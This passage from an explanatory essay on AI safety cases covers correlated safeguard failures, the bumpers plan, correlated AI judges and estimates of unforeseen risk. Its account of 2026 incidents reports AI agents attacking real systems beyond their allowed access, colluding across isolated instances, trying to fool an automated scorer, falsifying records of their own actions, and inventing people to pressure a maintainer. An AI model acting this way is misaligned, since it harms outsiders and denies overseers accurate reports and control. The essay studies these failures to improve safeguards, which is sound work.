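| 1% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.07% |
| 50% | 5.01% |
| 100% | 10% |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the 1.07% only to 1.01%, because the common cause would defeat it too. Halving *β* instead would lower the 1.07% to about 0.59%.

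*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundant barriers are not necessarily independent. Even a very reliable barrier may add little protection if it has the same main cause of failure as another. Engineers can reduce this risk by having barriers measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. The invented developer could similarly base its test and its monitor on different evidence. If both rely on the assistant's written reasoning, they will both fail if the assistant stops writing down its intentions.

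Safeguards built by separate teams are not necessarily independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding agents, which used 23 models in total, and again found substantial common failures. In another study, taking a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

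Safeguards seem to do better together when they work in different ways. In tests where nobody was adapting to the safeguards, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that when two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, 5.2% got past both, while only 1.3% got past both a judge and a simple rule-based filter. By the beta-factor formula for two safeguards, the two judges shared nearly half of their misses.

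A developer should therefore choose a new safeguard partly for its ability to catch what the existing ones miss. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of flaws. If a new one misses 5%, and the existing one misses all of those too, 5% of flaws get past both. If the new one instead misses 20%, independently of the first, only 2% get past both, even though it misses four times as many flaws on its own.

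### Do alignment techniques fail in the same conditions?

Dung and Mai asked how far alignment techniques have this problem. They compared seven:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and the ratings determine its rewards.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback:** another AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor's flawed guidance.
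- **Debate:** two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, as in the safety case sketch described earlier.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, then trains them to match the combined result, and repeats the process.

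They then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail. A technique counts as affected by a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition.

| Condition | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 | 0 |
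| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

These counts come from their summary table. Their discussion is slightly more pessimistic, also describing iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion, and Scientist AI as vulnerable to extreme capabilities.

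The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques easiest to add to current training. The same five conditions affect all three, so a developer who used them together might gain much less than the multiplication suggests. Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation affects both. Dung and Mai think this pair deserves more research, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice or how well it would fit with current training methods.

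Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It rests on theory and a reading of other people's work, and they deliberately chose general conditions, which makes overlap more likely. We can't estimate *β* from the counts, because two techniques might both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different models, and the table doesn't show how likely any of the conditions is. They also left out tests and monitors, which they think are promising additions because these work so differently from training. The analysis is most useful as a list of questions to ask about a particular combination of safeguards.

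### The bumpers plan

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a plan built entirely around imperfect checks in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He named it after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The plan is a loop:

1. The developer trains a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, using existing methods.
2. At several points, it audits the model with many methods at once, such as reading its internal activity and prompting it outside its usual role as an assistant.
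3. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, which might be a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled data.
4. It rewinds the training as far as necessary, corrects the cause and tries again.
5. It repeats this until the model appears well aligned. If attempts keep failing in the same way, it changes the plan.
6. It releases the model gradually and monitors it. A serious warning sign sends the developer back to step 3.

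Bowman assumes that ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned model, but that existing methods can also produce an aligned one, at least in ideal circumstances. He doubts researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict which attempts will succeed. He also assumes that if an early AGI system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The plan works only if the loop ends after a fairly small number of attempts and the resulting model is very likely to be aligned.

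Bowman expects about half a dozen good checks to be enough for systems roughly as capable as human experts, even if no single check is reliable. To get past all of them, a model that reasons no better than the people checking it would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from tests. Bowman notes that researchers had seen essentially no natural misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weak support, because researchers probably wouldn't know about a flaw that every check had missed.

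Results from 2026 suggest that the checks are less independent than the plan needs. Evaluation awareness weakens every check based on a model's behaviour at once, and a model's control over its written reasoning, as seen in GPT-6 Astra, weakens every check that relies on reading that reasoning. However, monitoring did catch the worst behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview, as the plan's later bumpers are meant to do.

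The main objection is that retraining until the checks pass selects for flaws the checks miss. Suppose the checks find a hidden goal in the research assistant, and each round of retraining has a 40% chance of removing the goal, a 50% chance of leaving it detectable, and a 10% chance of only making it undetectable to the checks. The developer retrains until the checks no longer find the goal, which takes two rounds on average, and one time in five the goal is still there. If each round had only a 10% chance of removing the goal and the same 10% chance of making it undetectable, the process would take five rounds on average, and the goal would still be there half the time. A developer that has needed many attempts should therefore have less confidence in the final clean result.

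Bowman raises this objection himself. He thinks a developer with excellent, varied checks could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, but an unlucky developer with only two or three checks could go wrong within a few attempts. Looking for the cause of each warning sign should help, because it makes a real repair more likely. Bowman also suggests adding new checks late in the process, since the earlier rounds could not have selected for models that evade them.

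Bowman also wants red teams to attack the whole set of checks. Researchers who know exactly how the checks work would build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If they succeed, the checks need improvement, but if they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways. He expects the plan to become less reliable for systems much better than people at reasoning, since such systems might find ways around the checks that no human red team would think of.

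He admits that the plan largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. He claims that, if AI progress stays fast, building and testing checks will bring a developer to any realistic level of confidence sooner than a deeper science of alignment would. He could be right even if the best available plan still exceeded the hypothetical developer's 1% limit.

### When studies rest on the same assumption

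Several pieces of evidence can also fail for the same reason. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but all ten might depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that the research assistant has a hidden goal, and each study's result is twice as likely if it doesn't. The table compares independent studies with studies that all depend on one theory. In the second case, the developer remains 90% confident in the theory, and the studies provide no evidence if the theory is false.

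| Number of studies | Chance of a hidden goal, independent studies | Chance of a hidden goal, one theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 1.0% |

Studies that depend on the theory can't bring the chance below 1%, no matter how many the developer adds. The 1% is the 10% chance that the theory is wrong multiplied by the 10% prior. One study that doesn't depend on the theory would lower the chance from 1% to about 0.5%.

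Before release, the developer would need controls that limit a scheming assistant's chance of causing a catastrophe to about 20%. If it treated ten such studies as independent, it would wrongly conclude that *s* was well below 0.2% even without control measures.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents may have the same weights, training data and reward model, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field rely on the same methods and concepts. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same tool, but others are not. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If the next model learned to manipulate its own training, the argument of every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. Investors had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis because they estimated the correlations between mortgage defaults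 from a period in which house prices had only risen.

Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AIs do the research. Thousands of agents may run on a single model, and they can produce so many papers that nobody can trace all the connections between them. Training agents to win human approval also tends to leave in place the mistakes that human reviewers overlook.

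Some experimental evidence supports this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a finding that many pairs of models make more correlated errors as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. An AI reviewer could approve a flawed alignment study for the same reason. But these experiments used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about open-ended research.

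Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a pretty good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply that scientists often correct mistakes through trial and error, whereas a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices. Their reply is strongest for very capable systems. With a weaker model in a restricted setting, a developer can tolerate finding some mistakes after release.

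Another reply is that people can trust AI-written research less. If they expect hidden errors, a thousand AI papers might persuade them no more than a few written by humans would. The developer would lose much of the benefit of automation but would not become falsely confident. People who still check the important results could also notice a repeated mistake and tell the agents to avoid it. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on people knowing roughly how much to discount the research, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to discount too little.

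Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving people less evidence to combine. An agent could periodically design a few new studies that capture most of what a large body of research found, so that people could check those studies closely. Safety engineers can also reveal assumptions that several claims share by using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others.

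### Testing for independence

The invented developer can measure how often its safeguards fail together. Suppose it plants 1,000 different flaws in copies of the assistant and tries all three safeguards on each one. If each safeguard misses 100 flaws and they fail independently, about one flaw should get past all three. If 11 do, the result fits a *β* of about 10%.

Evaluating three safeguards together requires counting the flaws that all three miss, because comparing them two at a time can be misleading. Suppose each safeguard misses 100 of 1,000 flaws. If the misses were independent, we would expect any two safeguards to miss ten of the same flaws, and all three to miss only one. But if every pair misses the same ten flaws, all three miss those ten, which is ten times as many as expected, even though each pair matches the prediction.

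Even if none of the 1,000 flaws got past all three safeguards, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. That bound holds only if the flaws are genuinely different from one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used another measure, the effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, it is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*].

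Kohli gave nine AI judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

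Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many questions on which they disagreed. Human judges were not fully independent either, but on the same questions they were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation between judges was stronger among the most accurate ones, even when they came from different companies, so a developer can't assume that a monitor bought from a competitor will provide an independent check. The researchers recommend first testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to estimate their accuracy and find their common mistakes, and then using those examples to choose how to combine the judges' votes on new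 cases.

Research is harder to test this way because alignment researchers often lack trusted answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results the AI agents have not seen. They also propose an exercise in which a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. A developer could use such exercises to learn which errors its human and AI reviewers both miss before relying on those reviewers to assess a real model.

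## Why does covering known failures not bound the unknown ones?

The developer in the invented plan must keep *u*, the risk from everything it has not named, at or below 0.3% to meet its 1% limit. Better remedies for reward hacking, scheming and misread instructions give it no estimate of *u*. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limitation in April 2026 in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after the report's date, it clarified that some passages covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

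Three kinds of unknown can make the developer's total wrong. One is a failure that nobody listed, which adds directly to *u*. For example, two hospital teams analysed the same antibiotics and both overlooked omitted doses.

Another kind of unknown failure is an unforeseen combination of known hazards. If the hazard log has 20 entries, they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so no team will examine them all. An impossible task and a network connection that a technician forgot to close might each be only a nuisance, but together they could lead the assistant to search somebody else's computer for a way to cheat. The developer could have a well-supported risk estimate for each entry but none for the pair.

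The safety argument itself can also contain an error. Even if the list of hazards is complete, the developer may have misjudged how likely the failures are or how well the safeguards work. Such an error can make *r*, *s*, *m* and *u* wrong at the same time, and listing more hazards would not correct it.

### When the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They answer that the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument being sound, then

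P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Now suppose the invented developer improves its safeguards until its safety case puts the total risk at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is unsound, and that the risk would be 20% in that event. The total is

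0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

which is over the limit. About nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong, so further work on the 0.1% would hardly help. The developer has to bring the chance of unsound reasoning below about 4.5%, or give the reviewer grounds to think that the risk would be well below 20% even if the reasoning failed. (Conservative Bayesian inference would assume that catastrophe is certain in that case, and the total would be 5.1%.)

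Ord and colleagues use retractions to get a rough lower bound on how many scientific papers are flawed. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. AI safety cases rest on a much younger science, and few outsiders get to check them, so 5% seems fairly generous to them.

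Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model (a simplified description of the system) and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside and had not yet been discovered. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test, had a good theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In an AI safety case, the theory might be that a system's written reasoning reflects its intentions, and the model might treat test tasks as typical of real ones. A calculation error could be a script that skips some of the logs.

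Experts can miss such flaws even when the stakes are enormous. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. It needed about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The safety argument also relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. Five years after the collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so this flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider opened.

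A second, independent argument can help a great deal. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. If the invented developer had two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be only 0.25%, and the total risk would be about 0.15%. Two arguments that share an assumption would provide much less protection, just like safeguards that share a cause of failure.

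A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Nobody has a plausible mechanism for such a disaster, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause one. With AI, people have described mechanisms in some detail, and *Big bang, low bar* adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It defends using these guesses because rough expert judgements are common in risk management, and there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is itself one of the choices.

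The same reasoning is less useful for putting a precise number on the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the collider physicists spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that such a number means little if the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger. But nobody knows that chance very well either. In the invented plan, a reviewer who changed 5% to 2% would lower the total to about 0.5%, and the plan would pass.

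### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

Incident records can give some idea of how many failures a list is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is based on how many kinds of incident have happened exactly once.

Suppose the developer has recorded *n* incidents and sorted them into kinds. Take one incident out of the log and check whether its kind appears among the others. It will be missing only if that kind has happened once. If *N*₁ kinds have happened once, then *N*₁ of the *n* incidents would have looked new to somebody who had seen all the rest. So

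P(the next incident is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁/*n*.

The algebra is short. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that any given incident is of kind *i*. The chance that kind *i* appears exactly once in *n* independent incidents is *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all the kinds gives the expected value of *N*₁, and dividing by *n* leaves

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term is the chance that the latest incident is of kind *i* and none of the *n* − 1 before it was. The sum is therefore the chance that the latest incident is of a new kind. The developer wants to know this chance for the next incident, which is only slightly different when the log is long.

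For example, the research assistant has had 50 minor incidents in its trials. It deleted the wrong file 18 times, cheated on a test 12 times, used the wrong machine 8 times and overran a time limit 5 times. The other 7 incidents were each of a kind that happened only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is therefore 7/50, or 14%. If the developer had claimed that its list of known failures was nearly complete, this would be good evidence against the claim.

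A low estimate would be much weaker evidence that the plan is safe, because the method counts incidents regardless of how bad they are. Suppose one incident in 10,000 is of an unseen kind that always ends in catastrophe. At 50 incidents a year, the chance of a catastrophe of this kind would be 0.5% a year, more than the developer has allowed for *u*. Yet this kind adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance that the next incident is new. A log of 1,000 incidents would have a 90% chance of containing no example of it, and the estimate could be zero.

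The estimate also assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. A more capable model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so kinds of failure that were once impossible may become possible. The old log contains no information about those failures.

### The summer of 2026 as a test of foresight

Several AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and companies in 2026, and developers disclosed most of the cases that summer. People had been listing AI failure modes for years, so these incidents give some idea of how well the lists cover real failures.

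In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises and the connection was open. For instance, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

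OpenAI's incident was larger. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with Redwood Research's chief scientist and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have wanted information that would help them fool the automated scorer.

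Most of the ingredients were familiar, but they appeared in a more serious form:

| Behaviour | What people already knew | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude pursued its task despite likely harm | Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in earlier models | Attacks on real systems during runs of 10 to 34 hours |
| Claude explained away inconvenient evidence | Another Claude model had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business | The reasoning could also mislead a monitor |
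| OpenAI's agents cheated on impossible tasks | Reward hacking was well known | Hundreds cooperated, some at the expense of their own tasks |
| OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scorer | Models had edited tests to get a pass | Agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions |

Anthropic concluded that its incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment. UK AISI was more surprised by its own July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI described signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", as quoted by The Record, and had not anticipated their severity. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had not seen such severe dishonesty in any internal evaluation. There was a partial precedent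 in an autonomous AI agent, described by Anthropic, that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

Whether any of this counts as new depends on how broadly people define a kind of failure, and so does the Good–Turing estimate. If all four of Anthropic's incidents count as recklessness, no kind has happened just once and the estimate is zero. If each counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. Broad categories may be useful for training, where one remedy might address the common cause. A person designing a monitor or a network needs narrower ones, because they can't work out what to block from "the model may be reckless".

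Listing a failure also did not mean that anyone was measuring it well. Before disclosing the incidents, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. It later built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely and had never run this type of exercise. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one without certain alignment training, partly because staff found it more usable. That version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than usual between training runs. Anthropic now thinks the choice was a mistake.

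The incidents also involved an unforeseen combination of a badly configured network, which was harmless as long as the model stayed on its task, and a reckless model, which was much less dangerous in a closed network. The exercises ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests. A monitor could even fail because of the behaviour it was meant to catch. When Anthropic tried an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when it wasn't shown the model's written reasoning, in which the model insisted that everything was simulated.

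Anthropic's first account also contained errors in its argument. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought the models had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed a set with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

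Even Cotra, one of the people investigating OpenAI's incident, had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and wanted the answers to their tasks (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). She did not expect them to organise on such a scale, make sacrifices for the group or go to such lengths to alter their records.

So researchers had foreseen most of the elements, but the developers' tests did not predict how severe the behaviour would be or how the elements would combine. Hindsight probably makes the lists look better than they were, because a vague entry such as "AI systems may collude" matches many possible events. A fairer test would be to have people write down, before a model's release, what they expect to go wrong and how badly.

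### Will new failures appear in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think developers cannot rely on experience to discover the most important failures they did not anticipate. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment has to work on the first critical try, meaning the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it goes wrong. People can study and correct failures before that point, but they may not survive a later one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left.

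They also need to explain why experience before that point would not be enough. They think new capabilities bring new failures, since a system that could not overpower anyone gives little evidence about how it would behave if it could. Soares argued in 2022 that capabilities may generalise much further than alignment. A learning system can correct mistaken beliefs about the world because they tend to produce bad results, but a system with the wrong goals can be extremely successful by its own standards. Good behaviour that held up in a weaker system might therefore disappear just as the system becomes dangerous.

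Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, accepted in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that there will be a first critical try, but rejected the claim that people can't learn much from earlier failures. Weaker systems can show the same problems in milder forms, and researchers can practise on those. Google DeepMind's plan relies on a similar hope when it assumes that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps.

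Events in 2026 provide some support for this view. The agents failed while people could still stop them, investigate and publish what they found. Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more varied alignment training and found less biased reasoning than in the released model. In the simulated exercise, the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. But the later models took those actions only when they stated that the situation was fake, which it was, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

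The feedback was also slow and unreliable. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Small steps in capability help only if people have time to examine one model before they rely on the next, and that time is getting shorter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, an improvement that used to take a year takes a little over six months.

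*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a further problem with small steps. In the plan it examines, each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, so one overly optimistic assessment could leave a misaligned AI checking its successor. If each of ten generations had an independent 2% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 18%, even if every step were small.

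Much of the disagreement is about whether a failure that people can survive and recognise will come before one they can't. The 2026 incidents don't settle this. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they left human investigators a lot to read, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that would hide from people effectively. Cotra thinks future groups of agents could conceal their actions better, and that another warning this clear may not come. She also judges that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, but this is a personal estimate, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. Her worry about concealment has better support. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified records of actions, although the examples they saw were small.

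### Christiano's worst-case method

Researchers can also look for failures before any model has them. In an essay on his research methodology, Christiano (2021) describes doing this on paper. He proposes a way of training an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story, even if it is unlikely, in which the training produces a system that deliberately works against people. If he finds one, he changes or abandons the proposal and starts again.

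*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, turns this into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". Their example is an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The builder suggests training the AI to answer questions about the diamond on cases where people can check the answers. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe, instead of what it knows. Both ways of answering score perfectly in training but give different answers when a thief tampers with the camera, so the builder has to find a strategy that rules out the wrong one. The report describes a series of strategies and gives a counterexample to each.

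This method is well suited to the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares raise, because the breaker can imagine a much more capable system than anyone has built. A good counterexample can also eliminate a proposal in an afternoon. A single strategy that survived could cover many failures that nobody had described separately.

But the search is still limited to what the breaker can think of. As with a red team, failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence if the search was poor, and a breaker who shares the builder's assumptions about how AI systems learn may miss the same problems. The method can also be too strict for a developer who has to choose among imperfect plans. It might rule out a training method because of a story with a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, a risk the invented developer could tolerate. The method is therefore better for finding weaknesses in a plan than for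 estimating *u*.

### Arguments that need no list

Some safeguards work whatever the cause of the failure. They can lower *u* directly, and they limit the damage if the developer's other arguments are wrong. If such safeguards cut the risk under unsound reasoning from the 20% in the earlier calculation to 5%, the total risk would fall from 1.1% to about 0.35%.

**Limited capability.** If the assistant is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its motives don't matter. This is probably the strongest argument of this type while the assistant stays that weak, but the developer has to measure its capability correctly. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents, working together, reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even with a long run. A test of a single copy would have underestimated them. The developer should test groups of assistants, with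 the tools and time they could realistically get.

A system that cannot reach anything important has trouble doing severe harm. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Suppose *u* is 3% without access limits, and the limits fail 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the limits reduce *u* to 0.15%, well within the developer's allowance.

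An AI's failures and the failures of its access limits may well not be independent, because an agent in trouble may look for a way out. OpenAI's agents did this when they could not complete their tasks, and they turned a store of software packages into a message board. A developer who relies on access limits has to list possible exits instead of possible AI failures. That is usually an improvement, since engineers understand computer networks much better than neural networks, but the list may still be incomplete. The exits can also be embarrassingly simple. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also received internet access by mistake, and broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company.

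Gradual release, starting with a few users and reversible tasks, limits how much harm an unknown failure can do before somebody sees it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that control should depend mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, because that is how Anthropic found Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

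Small stages still miss rare failures. If an unknown failure happens once in 20,000 tasks, a first stage of 1,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of triggering it. After another 10,000 tasks, the cumulative chance is about 42%. Working in stages helps if the first occurrence is minor and somebody notices it, but not if the first occurrence is the catastrophe.

A stopping rule can respond to an effect even when nobody knows the cause. On 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the attack on the outside software project, and stopped all related evaluations. They could do this without having predicted that a model would invent people to pressure a maintainer. But Infobae reports that the episode began on 25 July, so the monitoring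 limited the harm but did not prevent it.

A developer can't count on the model to stop itself. In Anthropic's replays of that attack, the chance that Mythos 5 would begin it fell from 83% to 13% when the model was warned beforehand that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Infobae reports, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real.

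People can also disagree about whether a rule applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A threshold is much less useful if a developer can cross it and find out from a reviewer months later.

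In the invented plan, the developer commits only to withdrawing the assistant if a test or monitor finds a serious case. A safer plan would have ordinary software cut the assistant off whenever it contacts a machine outside an approved set, before anyone judges how serious the case is. Someone with no stake in the release should then decide whether to restart it. If reviewers can't agree whether the assistant has crossed a threshold, the developer should act as if it has.

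## Could a mathematical proof replace the evidence?

In formal verification, engineers write down precisely what a system must do and then prove mathematically that it does. They might be able to do this for software that cuts the assistant off whenever it contacts an unapproved machine, because such software could be small and simple.

### A small proof

Consider again the small program that stops the assistant from deleting any file without a backup. We can call it the gate. It receives every deletion request and carries it out only if it finds another copy of the file. The specification is that at least one copy of every file always remains.

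An engineer tries to prove this by induction, which means showing that the claim is true at the start and that no single request can make it false. At the start, every file has at least one copy. Suppose this is still true when a request arrives. If the gate refuses, nothing changes. If the gate deletes the file, it has just found another copy, and that copy remains. The claim is therefore still true after the request, and so after any number of requests.

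This proof has a mistake. Two instances of the assistant might each ask, at the same moment, to delete one of the last two copies of a file. If the gate runs both checks before it carries out either deletion, each check finds the other copy, both deletions go ahead, and the file is gone. Testers could easily run the gate 10,000 times without seeing this happen. The engineer would discover the problem when a proof-checking program rejected the step "that copy remains". If the engineer then makes the gate finish each request before it starts the next, the proof works.

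The proof doesn't depend on the assistant's goals, so the gate works equally well against a confused assistant and a scheming one, as long as every deletion goes through it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing something similar for powerful AI systems that act in the physical world. Their design has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
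- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
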